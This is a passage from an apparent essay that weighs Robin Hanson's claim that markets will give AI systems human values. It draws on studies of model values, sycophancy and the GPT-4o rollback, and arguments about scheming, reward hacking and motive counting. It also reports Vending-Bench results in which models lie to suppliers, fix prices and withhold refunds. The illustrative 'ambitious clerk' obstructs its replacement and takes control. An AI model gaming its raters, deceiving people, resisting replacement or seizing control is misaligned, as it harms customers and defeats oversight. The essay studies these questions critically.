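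In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and compared the most common answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. The models' answers were closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. Agreement was highest in Scandinavia and central Europe and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.09 higher for Sweden than for Bulgaria, and about 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims. These gaps are modest, but differences in the countries' social make-up didn't explain the gaps between countries.

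A high score can overstate agreement. For each question, Wightman and colleagues divide the distance between the two answers by the number of possible answers and subtract the result from 1, so a model that always picks the middle of a five-point scale can never score below 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement, 0.745, but it was also one of two models that tended to answer near the middle, and it refused to answer about a fifth of the time. The researchers left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, where some of the largest disagreements might have appeared.

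Questionnaires can show how stable a model's answers are. When Zhang and colleagues added situations involving social norms or hierarchy to their prompts, the norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values and the hierarchy shifted six. Benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare hardly moved. If a model professed much less benevolence whenever the prompt included a boss, that would be good evidence that it didn't hold the value. Stable answers are weaker evidence that it does, because several motives could produce them. The models' training data probably also covers the World Values Survey and its results, which is one reason Wightman and colleagues used a different survey.

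Perfect answers about honesty may show only that a model understands honesty. An employer can check a human applicant's answers against references and a work history. The equivalent for an AI, which none of these surveys included, would be to test whether its answers predict what it does in a long task where honesty lowers its score.

### More reinforcement learning

Developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues expect it to keep growing. The more a model learns at this stage, the less characters from human writing may shape its behavior. Researchers disagree about how much it can learn. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining text. Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

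Marks and colleagues have the informal impression, from working with one company's models, that thinking of an assistant as a character predicted its behaviour as well after the expansion as before. They think the account could weaken if developers trained AIs for very unfamiliar work, such as interpreting industrial sensors or directly running hundreds of scattered factories. The hospital's clerk might reach that point if it dealt with suppliers' AIs mostly through coded bids. No novel contains an honest character who does that job, so the clerk would have to extend what it had learned about honesty from very different people, while earning high scores for whatever won the bid.

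Pretraining text now includes a great deal about earlier chatbots, and new models draw on it when they play an AI. Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of malign ones made it behave worse. Anthropic already trains its models on stories about admirable AIs. A developer could use such stories to preserve a decent character through heavy reinforcement learning, but that character would then come more from what the company chose to write and less from the rest of human literature.

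## Why good work does not reveal a motive

The developer of an AI purchasing clerk scores it on its orders during training, and the hospital that uses it later judges it on its orders too. Neither sees what the clerk wants. If several motives would lead to the same orders, no one can tell from a good record which motive the clerk has, and rewarding the orders does not favour one of these motives over another. This is the main logical gap in Hanson's third premise, that steady pressure to act as if one had human values eventually produces them.

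### Three clerks with the same record

Three hospital clerks might have different motives. The caring clerk wants the hospital and its patients to do well. The score-seeking clerk wants high ratings. The ambitious clerk wants to control purchasing for every hospital in the country one day, and cooperates for now because hospitals don't promote clerks they distrust.

| Situation | Caring clerk | Score-seeking clerk | Ambitious clerk | Does it come up at work? |
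|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine order with a full audit | Buys honestly | Buys honestly | Buys honestly | Daily |
| A check that counts quotes without reading them | Collects real quotes | Forges one if that scores better | Forges one if a lower score would endanger its position | Sometimes |
| An overcharge that nobody else will ever notice | Reports it | Ignores it | Ignores it, unless reporting it would win trust | Often |
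| A plan to replace the clerk with a better one | Helps with the handover | Helps if someone rates the handover | Obstructs it if it safely can | Rarely |
| Control of all the records, with nobody able to overrule the clerk | Keeps buying what patients need | Gives itself top ratings | Takes over the purchasing | Never |

Nearly all of the clerk's record consists of routine orders, which the clerk would handle the same way under any of the motives. Unnoticed overcharges do bring out the difference, perhaps every week, but nobody scores how the clerk handles them because nobody notices them. The difference would be clearest in the last situation, where the employer can no longer dismiss the clerk, but an employer who still has that power cannot create the situation for real.

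Bayes' rule shows how much a record can tell us:

$$\frac{P(\text{care}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{score-seeking}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{care})}{P(\text{score-seeking})}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{care})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{score-seeking})}.$$

If both motives predict every scored action with certainty, the last fraction is 1, so the odds after any number of orders are the same as before the clerk started work.

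Suppose that in 1% of cases the raters mistakenly reward a bad action, such as a forged quote that makes the folder look complete. The caring clerk then has a 99% chance of doing what the raters reward in each case, and a chance of $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of doing so in all of 300 cases. A score-seeking clerk that can predict the raters perfectly matches them every time, so a perfect score shifts the odds towards score-seeking by a factor of about 20. The odds shift just as much towards the ambitious clerk if it copies the score-seeker while it waits. Cutting the raters' error rate to 0.1% raises the caring clerk's chance of a perfect score over 300 cases to 74%, but over 3,000 cases its chance is again about 5%.

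This example is an illustration, not a model of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Gradient descent makes small changes to a partly formed network rather than choosing among finished motives and discarding any that lose a point, and it may do little to change a clerk that already earns 99% of the available reward. The score-seeker also needs to know where the raters go wrong, which a network early in training wouldn't. The example does show that imperfect scoring can be worse than uninformative, because it can favour the wrong motive.

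### Learning to do whatever scores well

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra examines this problem in detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do any research job a person can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and finally to earn rewards that depend largely on human judgment. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that the training method works, and that the company takes only obvious safety measures. She makes these assumptions to see what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't claim that all three are true.

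To do research well, Alex has to understand a lot about the world, including its own training. Cotra compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Whenever the people rating Alex are wrong and Alex knows it, Alex earns more reward by agreeing with them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she writes, Alex would have done better by lying about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. She calls this strategy "playing the training game". Alex tries to look as good as possible to the raters, and knowingly goes against their intentions whenever that increases its reward.

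Magma could hire more careful raters, set traps, or punish bad behaviour that it discovers later. Cotra expects these measures to make Alex behave well in daily use, but thinks Alex would keep playing the training game, since it would learn what the new raters miss and how to recognise a trap. Honesty could earn as much reward as playing the training game only if training never rewarded dishonesty, and even then it would not earn more.

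She also considers whether Alex might want to help people. Even then, it would have to behave in training just as a pure reward-maximiser would, because training would otherwise push it away from that goal or from acting on it. Many other goals would therefore have produced the same behaviour and rewards. She grants that a wish to help is more likely than a random goal such as making paperclips, because it would have earned reward early on, when Alex understood little about its situation. But curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly would also have earned reward at that stage.

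Cotra expects the obvious safety measures to remove prejudiced speech, costly mistakes and most other faults that would put off customers or regulators. So a company could make an AI that sells well and passes every inspection without having settled what the AI's motives are. Hanson's second premise, that AIs sell better if they act as if they had human values, would then be true, but his conclusion wouldn't follow.

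The weakest step is the inference from "dishonesty sometimes scores higher" to "training will produce an AI that plays the game". Some researchers told Cotra that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy for a network to learn, so training would settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. She thinks it is brittle to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist yet happen to be too weak to replace honesty with a higher-scoring strategy. How convincing her reply is depends on how much reward honesty loses. If raters err often and predictably, an honest model loses a lot of reward, and it is hard to see why training would keep it honest. If their errors are rare and scattered, exploiting them may add too little reward for training to favor it. Cotra says she isn't confident in the argument.

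### Predicting motives from what training selects

In late 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a general way of reasoning about such cases. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates it. The model starts from "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever goes on inside an AI that drives its choices. Some patterns lead to actions that make developers or their training procedures more likely to keep those patterns. The model uses a diagram of causes and effects to show the consequences of an AI's actions. One possible consequence is that the pattern behind those actions still has influence when the AI is in use. The model predicts that the finished AI will have the patterns whose actions are best at bringing this about.

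Three kinds of pattern do well by this measure. "Fitness-seekers", like the score-seeking clerk, want to be selected or want something very close to it, such as reward. "Schemers", like the ambitious clerk, want to be selected because it gives them power they can use later for nearly any purpose. "Kludges" are bundles of narrower wants that happened to pay off in training. A clerk of this kind might like folders with three quotes in them and department heads who say thank you, without caring about ratings or having any plan for the future.

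The caring clerk is not on this list because all three patterns do whatever scores highest in training, including exploiting faulty checks, which the caring clerk refuses to do. It would belong on the list only if the checks were good enough that caring never lowered its score.

In the real world, the three could behave very differently. If a clerk forges quotes because it wants reward, a far more capable clerk with the same motive might find new ways to get reward, including manipulating the people who give it. A kludge that forges quotes out of habit is unlikely to pursue any strategy that its training never covered. Forgery in a test therefore doesn't show how worried the hospital should be. The post compares this with people's varying appetites for risk, which all come from the same ancestral past but now lead people to become entrepreneurs, extreme athletes or criminals.

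The model makes a prediction only when some patterns are better than others at getting themselves selected, and here they are equally good. It also leaves out an AI thinking about its own aims and revising them, which, according to the post, "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". A clerk that began as a bundle of habits might become kinder or worse through such reflection. The model is most useful for countering the assumption that good conduct in training must come from good motives, because it describes at least three other possible sources.

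### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a similar gap by pointing to human evolution. Over an immense number of generations, natural selection kept the genes that left more surviving descendants. Yet few people want to leave as many descendants as possible. Cotra draws the same comparison and says we ended up wanting things like sex, companionship, money and prestige. When our ancestors were foragers, acting on such desires mostly led to children. With contraception, people can satisfy many of the same desires without having children.

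On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks from the owner, or seeing bright colours. They think it would most likely have many such preferences, which together produce a red barn in training but would produce something unpredictable if the AI became much smarter. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* makes the same claim about helpful chatbots. A model that deeply wants to help and a model with stranger drives would both act helpfully in typical cases, so telling them apart requires looking at unusual ones, and it cites cases of Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* claims that such an AI needn't resent its makers, and that our extinction would be a side effect of its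 pursuing something that seems pointless to us.

Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Whether this is likely in AI depends on how much AI training has in common with evolution.

Evolution could act only on genes. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that, in other animals, what each generation learned died with it, so it passed on only its genes. People also pass on part of what they learn. A genome influences what a person ends up wanting only rather distantly, whereas a developer directly adjusts the weights that produce the AI's behaviour, and can do so again the next day. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that direct access doesn't help much if nobody understands the weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* says engineers know even less about how weights relate to behaviour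 than biologists know about DNA.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding. It accepts that evolved creatures have practically no hope of being perfectly aligned with what selection favoured. Neither the human nor the dog genome contains an innate concept of what that was. But gradient descent is far better at putting complex concepts into a network. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, can define genetic fitness.

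Claude can define a concept without caring about it, so this doesn't show that it wants what its makers want. The reply is still a good one, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them desire it and produced hunger and lust instead. A language model does have concepts of honesty and patients' welfare, and training could strengthen its attachment to them. But it also has a very good concept of what raters like, and where raters make mistakes, acting on that concept will get higher ratings than acting on the other two.

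Other critics think the analogy is outdated. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, researchers now have direct evidence of how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar circumstances, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than a comparison with natural selection, which never had a goal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor rather than a theory that data could refute. The complaint is fair for claims about early AIs, because experimenters can train a model in some situations and observe it in others. It has less force against claims about AIs that nobody could correct, because no experiment has yet included one.

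### Counting the possible motives

Some writers go further and argue that an AI's good conduct probably hides a bad motive. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* discusses a version of this argument. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave for now. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than honest AIs among the models that score well, so other things being equal, we should expect to get a schemer.

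Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks will memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, because far more functions do that than match the real pattern. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. It learned to add even though the share of functions that fit the 992 examples and also get most other sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

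Some networks fit their training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some on purpose by rewarding a network for failing on data outside its training set. These networks had nearly perfect scores on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training somehow doesn't produce such networks, even though their weights were often close to those of networks that work.

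Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility gets equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The results of applying it depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, we can infer little from the number of possible goals without knowing how training arrives at one.

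In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several defenders of counting reply that one should weight each goal by how readily training would produce it, which mostly means by how simple it is. A weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn addition, because addition is simple. One defender adds that every goal fits the training data equally well for an AI clever enough to scheme, and that "the goal is to be helpful" takes more specifying than leaving the goal to chance. Another commenter asks what counting still contributes once the goals are weighted, and the exchange doesn't settle this. The disagreement is now entirely about the weights, which nobody involved could measure.

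Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when they moved it. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of training rounds was enough to fix this. Countless bizarre rules also fit those rounds, but the program learned none of them. So a few cases that separate two motives can help a lot, if the trainers think to include them and score them correctly. The program also had no notion that anyone was training it, so it couldn't have been collecting the coin only until training ended.

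Belrose and Pope therefore refute the counting argument on its own. But they also put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less, which doesn't follow, because refuting an argument that scheming will happen isn't evidence that it won't. The 2026 essay is more careful. It accepts that counting gives some evidence and questions any claim to predict AI motives with certainty, in either direction.

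Their success also gives little support to Hanson's view. The example of the three clerks needed only one rival motive and some bad ratings, not a count of goals. All 992 sums were labelled with the right answer, so a network that learned the pattern learned addition. If the teacher had consistently marked some wrong sums as right, a network that learned well would have learned the teacher's mistakes. Cotra makes the same point when she says that Alex's eventual seizure of power would be a case of generalising well.

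Belrose and Pope also make an argument that would remove the problem altogether. They doubt that an AI has a true goal underneath its behaviour. In their view, it learns habits suited to various contexts, and people label the pattern a "goal" afterwards. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection couldn't make a frog that aims at flies in particular, since snapping at any small black dot would feed it equally well. They answer that the frog has no such exact aim, and that evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves properly in the situations it is likely to meet.

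This seems right for a frog in its pond, but people worry about AI because it may meet situations that its training never covered. In those situations, an AI clerk whose goal is like snapping at flies would behave differently from one whose goal is like snapping at dots. Belrose and Pope accept that different goals must produce different behaviour in some possible situation. They also list as an open question which of an AI's learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Someone who dislikes talk of hidden motives can describe the whole problem in terms of behaviour, since what an AI does in the situations where it was scored doesn't determine what it will do in others.

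One hospital example is meant to show that a crude internal goal needn't make a system dangerous. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans to choose from, the system would find a freak plan that exploits a flaw in the second program's ratings, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. It wouldn't plot to blackmail the hospital's managers. The example offers some reassurance about scheming, but no reason to hope that the system would care about the patient.

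### The head start from human writing

The final odds in the clerk example depend on the starting odds as well as on the record. If the caring motive starts out 20 times as likely as the score-seeking one, then 300 cases with a 1% error rate make the two about equally likely. If it starts out a thousand times as likely, it is still about 50 times as likely after those cases. Pretraining on human text could give the caring motive such a lead, since a network that selects from human characters has many honest ones to choose from and few that spend years feigning loyalty to serve an inhuman goal.

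This reply is strongest against the ambitious clerk, because people who conceal every trace of an alien purpose for decades are rare in life and uncommon even in fiction. It is weaker against the score-seeker, because human writing is full of people who work for marks, bonuses and the boss's approval. A fixed lead also disappears if training continues long enough with the same flaws. At an error rate of 1%, the thousand-to-one lead is gone after about 690 cases.

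Human-like motives might not make an AI safe, because they might lead it to want its freedom. Cotra points out that the copies of Alex would live under the nearly absolute control of a group that didn't share their values, and that ordinary people in that position wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel. She is replying to people who argue that AIs willing to do us great harm should be rare because few humans are psychopaths. Hanson agrees about the danger, and advises in Quillette against enslaving any AI that could plausibly resent it.

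### Testing in unusual situations

Hanson replies that firms also test AIs in unusual situations, as they do with people. Testers would deliberately create more of the cases in the table where the three clerks act differently. The coin game shows how well this can work, and a hospital could easily plant an overcharge and see which clerks report it.

Forum readers of *“What Are Reasonable AI Fears?” by Robin Hanson* (2023), a post of excerpts from Hanson, disagreed about his claim that makers and customers roughly choose an AI's values. One thought that current technology can't come close to allowing this. Another answered that GPT-4 was plainly aligned compared with the raw model it came from, and that deception was possible but unlikely. A third objected that methods that work on deceptive humans won't work on a deceiver far more capable than we are.

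These readers partly have different clerks in mind. A planted overcharge can expose a score-seeker that doesn't expect anyone to check. It exposes the ambitious clerk only if that clerk doesn't realise it is a test. An AI that recognises tests will pass them whatever its motives, just as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and passed them. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training may raise a model's scores on such tests without changing its motives, and calls for methods that can tell rival motives apart.

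Still, tests can keep an AI honest without revealing what it wants. Suppose the ambitious clerk would gain 1 unit by stealing from the hospital, but would lose 9 if the opportunity was a trap. It steals only if it thinks the chance of a trap is below 10%. If the hospital makes one in five tempting opportunities a well-disguised trap, the clerk will buy honestly even though it doesn't care about honesty. Much of Hanson's thinking about people works this way, so he may be content with it.

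If success would instead bring the clerk 1,000 units, because nobody could punish it afterwards, it will take the opportunity unless it is more than 99% sure of a trap. Cotra points out that developers can't safely put humanity at an AI's mercy to see what it would do. Hanson's tests protect well against forged quotes and petty theft, where the hospital can dismiss the clerk the next morning.

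## What customers and competition reward in AI systems

A hospital that can stop using an AI purchasing clerk also influences what the next one will be like, because the developer wants to keep the hospital's business. Hanson relies on this influence in two of his premises. His second premise is that an AI sells better if it acts as if it had human values, and his fourth is that makers and customers constantly see how AIs behave and correct them. Companies have now sold AI systems long enough that there is some evidence on both premises.

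### The manners of a good assistant

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied which values Anthropic's assistant Claude expresses when ordinary customers use it. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and label the considerations that seemed to guide each reply. For example, if someone complained about their job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The labels covered 3,307 different values.

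A few of Claude's values dominated. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. Authenticity, the most common value among users, appeared in only 3.8%, although the labelling counted users' values only when users stated them outright. Claude's most common values are qualities that employers ask for, which is roughly what Hanson's second premise predicts. This also fits his remark that people create a narrower persona for work.

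Claude usually supported users' values. When it replied supportively to users who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is responsiveness or flattery. Claude strongly resisted users in 3.0% of conversations, typically when they wanted something harmful, such as hacking techniques.

These are values in a weaker sense than Hanson's conclusion requires. Huang and colleagues count as a value any consideration that appears to influence a reply, and they accept that conversations alone can't fully reveal what underlies the replies. Claude may also be biased towards finding helpfulness when it labels its own replies, though human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

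The study also doesn't separate what customers want from what Anthropic wants. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and in January 2026 it published a new "constitution" describing the character it wants Claude to have. OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Both companies would want a helpful, clear and thorough assistant even if they cared only about revenue. Some of their other rules probably cost them money. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not tell even white lies, or encourage people to depend on it when that isn't good for them. The Model Spec discourages flattery. An assistant that flattered people and kept them talking might well sell more subscriptions.

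Refusals are harder to classify. Each one disappoints a customer, but a company whose model helps someone write malware may end up in court, and hospitals don't want to buy from a company like that. Anthropic evidently noticed that customers dislike needless refusals, since Claude Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than its predecessor.

Of the traits a developer might want in its AI, honesty toward people who aren't customers is the hardest to explain by sales. If a hospital's AI purchasing clerk won't bluff a glove supplier about a rival's prices, the hospital pays more for gloves and the supplier benefits. Anthropic also asks for this kind of honesty in Claude's constitution. Tests in which Claude runs a business show fairly clearly whether it is honest in this way.

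### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). "Sycophancy" is the usual term for an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

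OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe, and gives each signal a weight. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under ChatGPT's replies. The company thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

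For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If the thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.62. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery although nobody at the company wanted that.

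Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the company's release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

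*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that once everyone had the update, people complained that ChatGPT had become obsequious. TechYes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". By Sunday 27 April, the company agreed that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let such faults block a release.

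Hanson could fairly claim this as a success. Customers saw the fault within days, and the maker removed it without intervention from a court or regulator. But customers' ratings had helped cause the fault, and the customers in the trial had approved of it. Some of the people who complained may have pressed thumbs-up the week before, because compliments that please at first become tiresome with repetition. The maker fixed the fault quickly because the flattery was blatant. A model that agreed with people slightly too often could have earned the same good ratings without anyone noticing a problem.

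When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or that the new model was cold. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. These users weren't asking for the April update, which had lasted less than a week, and some of them may simply have preferred GPT-4o's writing. Still, their demand favoured a model with a reputation for agreeing with people.

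The same thing could happen to the hospital's AI purchasing clerk. If a department head asks it to split a 12,000-dollar order to avoid needing a signature and it refuses, the department head can give it a thumbs-down. The finance office would welcome the refusal but never sees the conversation.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

OpenAI's users supplied one training signal among several. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns only from its audience's approval. The title takes the name Moloch, an ancient god, from a well-known essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

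The study used three simulated markets. In the first, a model wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. In the second, it wrote campaign statements for real candidates from their biographies. In the third, it turned news articles into social media posts. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Then 20 simulated customers, voters or readers commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all 20, each with a different personality.

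El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning", the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. In "text feedback", it also learned to predict what each member of the audience had said. The penalty that training reduces is then

$$-\ln P(\text{winning message})-\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ln P(\text{comment}_i),$$

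which is the penalty from pretraining applied to the winning message and the audience's comments. Neither method rewards or punishes truthfulness unless the audience happens to care about it.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles in each market, and used GPT-4o to check for faults such as false claims about a product. The table gives some results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

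| Market and model | Win rate after training | Fault | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

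The faults became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both training methods, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular.

El and Zou's summary gives these changes as relative increases, such as 14.0% more deceptive marketing and 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which can make small effects look large. The 14.0% amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024, which is less than the variation in GPT-4o's repeated verdicts on the untrained model. The 188.6% amounts to about 32 more false posts and is much harder to dismiss. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of personality, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change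 on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. Whether populist rhetoric is a fault is also debatable, since it sometimes expresses what voters think.

Real people also preferred the trained sales model's pitches, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. One pitch, for a smartwatch case, praised the "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't say what the case was made of. Someone comparing two pitches on a screen can't check the material, so an invented detail can only help the seller.

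Real shops give buyers more protection. A customer who receives a hard plastic case can return it and leave an angry review, and American law forbids deceptive sales practices. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications that simulated users don't. News readers have less protection. In one post, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article reported at least 78. Hardly any reader would discover the mistake, and the rest would have no reason to stop reading.

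AI makers can set their own limits. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's paid service, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its political content. They met no similar barrier for sales or social media.

### Businesses run by AI

In 2025 the startup Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's office and let a Claude model run it, in an experiment Anthropic called Project Vend. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the model gave goods away and turned down good deals. The model also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. In this shop, too, customers pushed the AI to please them at the owner's expense.

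Newer models could run vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025. Andon Labs handed a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to AI agents in April 2026, and both were still losing money that September.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business. The original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), was meant to test whether models could keep a simple job going for a long time. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from one machine. It uses email to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

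Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) provides most of the scores and behavior described below. This includes the models' behavior in the Arena, a version of the test in which several models run competing vending machines in the same place.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
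| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for each soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price.

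In the Arena in July 2026, Opus 5 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia reports that Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus sold no water that night and matched the price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified. Opus broke 11 agreements with its rivals during the games, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus never lied directly to a customer, but it deliberately ignored people to whom it owed refunds. According to TechFeed, news of these games came out five days after Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

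Conduct hasn't steadily improved or worsened from one Claude model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar but never paid it, reasoning that "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, and that it still joined some cartels. The later Claude Fable 5 again lied to suppliers and fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

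Differences in how well the models plan, haggle and choose suppliers could explain why honesty seems to lower earnings in Opus 4.8's case and raise them in GPT-6 Astra's. Astra's result does show that a model can top the table without lying. A fairer comparison would use two copies of one model, train or instruct one to be honest, and measure how much less it earned.

The simulation also leaves out much of what Hanson relies on to keep people honest. Andon Labs says that sales depend on factors such as season, weather and price, and doesn't mention the operator's reputation, so cheating a customer may not reduce the model's future sales. The management in the Arena accepted complaints but never acted on them. A person playing a game with no police, and told that only the bank balance mattered, might also invent quotes. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, replies that people generally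 know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown current models do.

The models often recognise that they are in a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026 and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled reading the paper about the test, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took a customer's complaint for an exam question. It was partly right, since Andon Labs deliberately includes failing suppliers and demands for refunds. Its behaviour in this test, good or bad, would reveal little about how it would treat a real customer.

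### What the market can see

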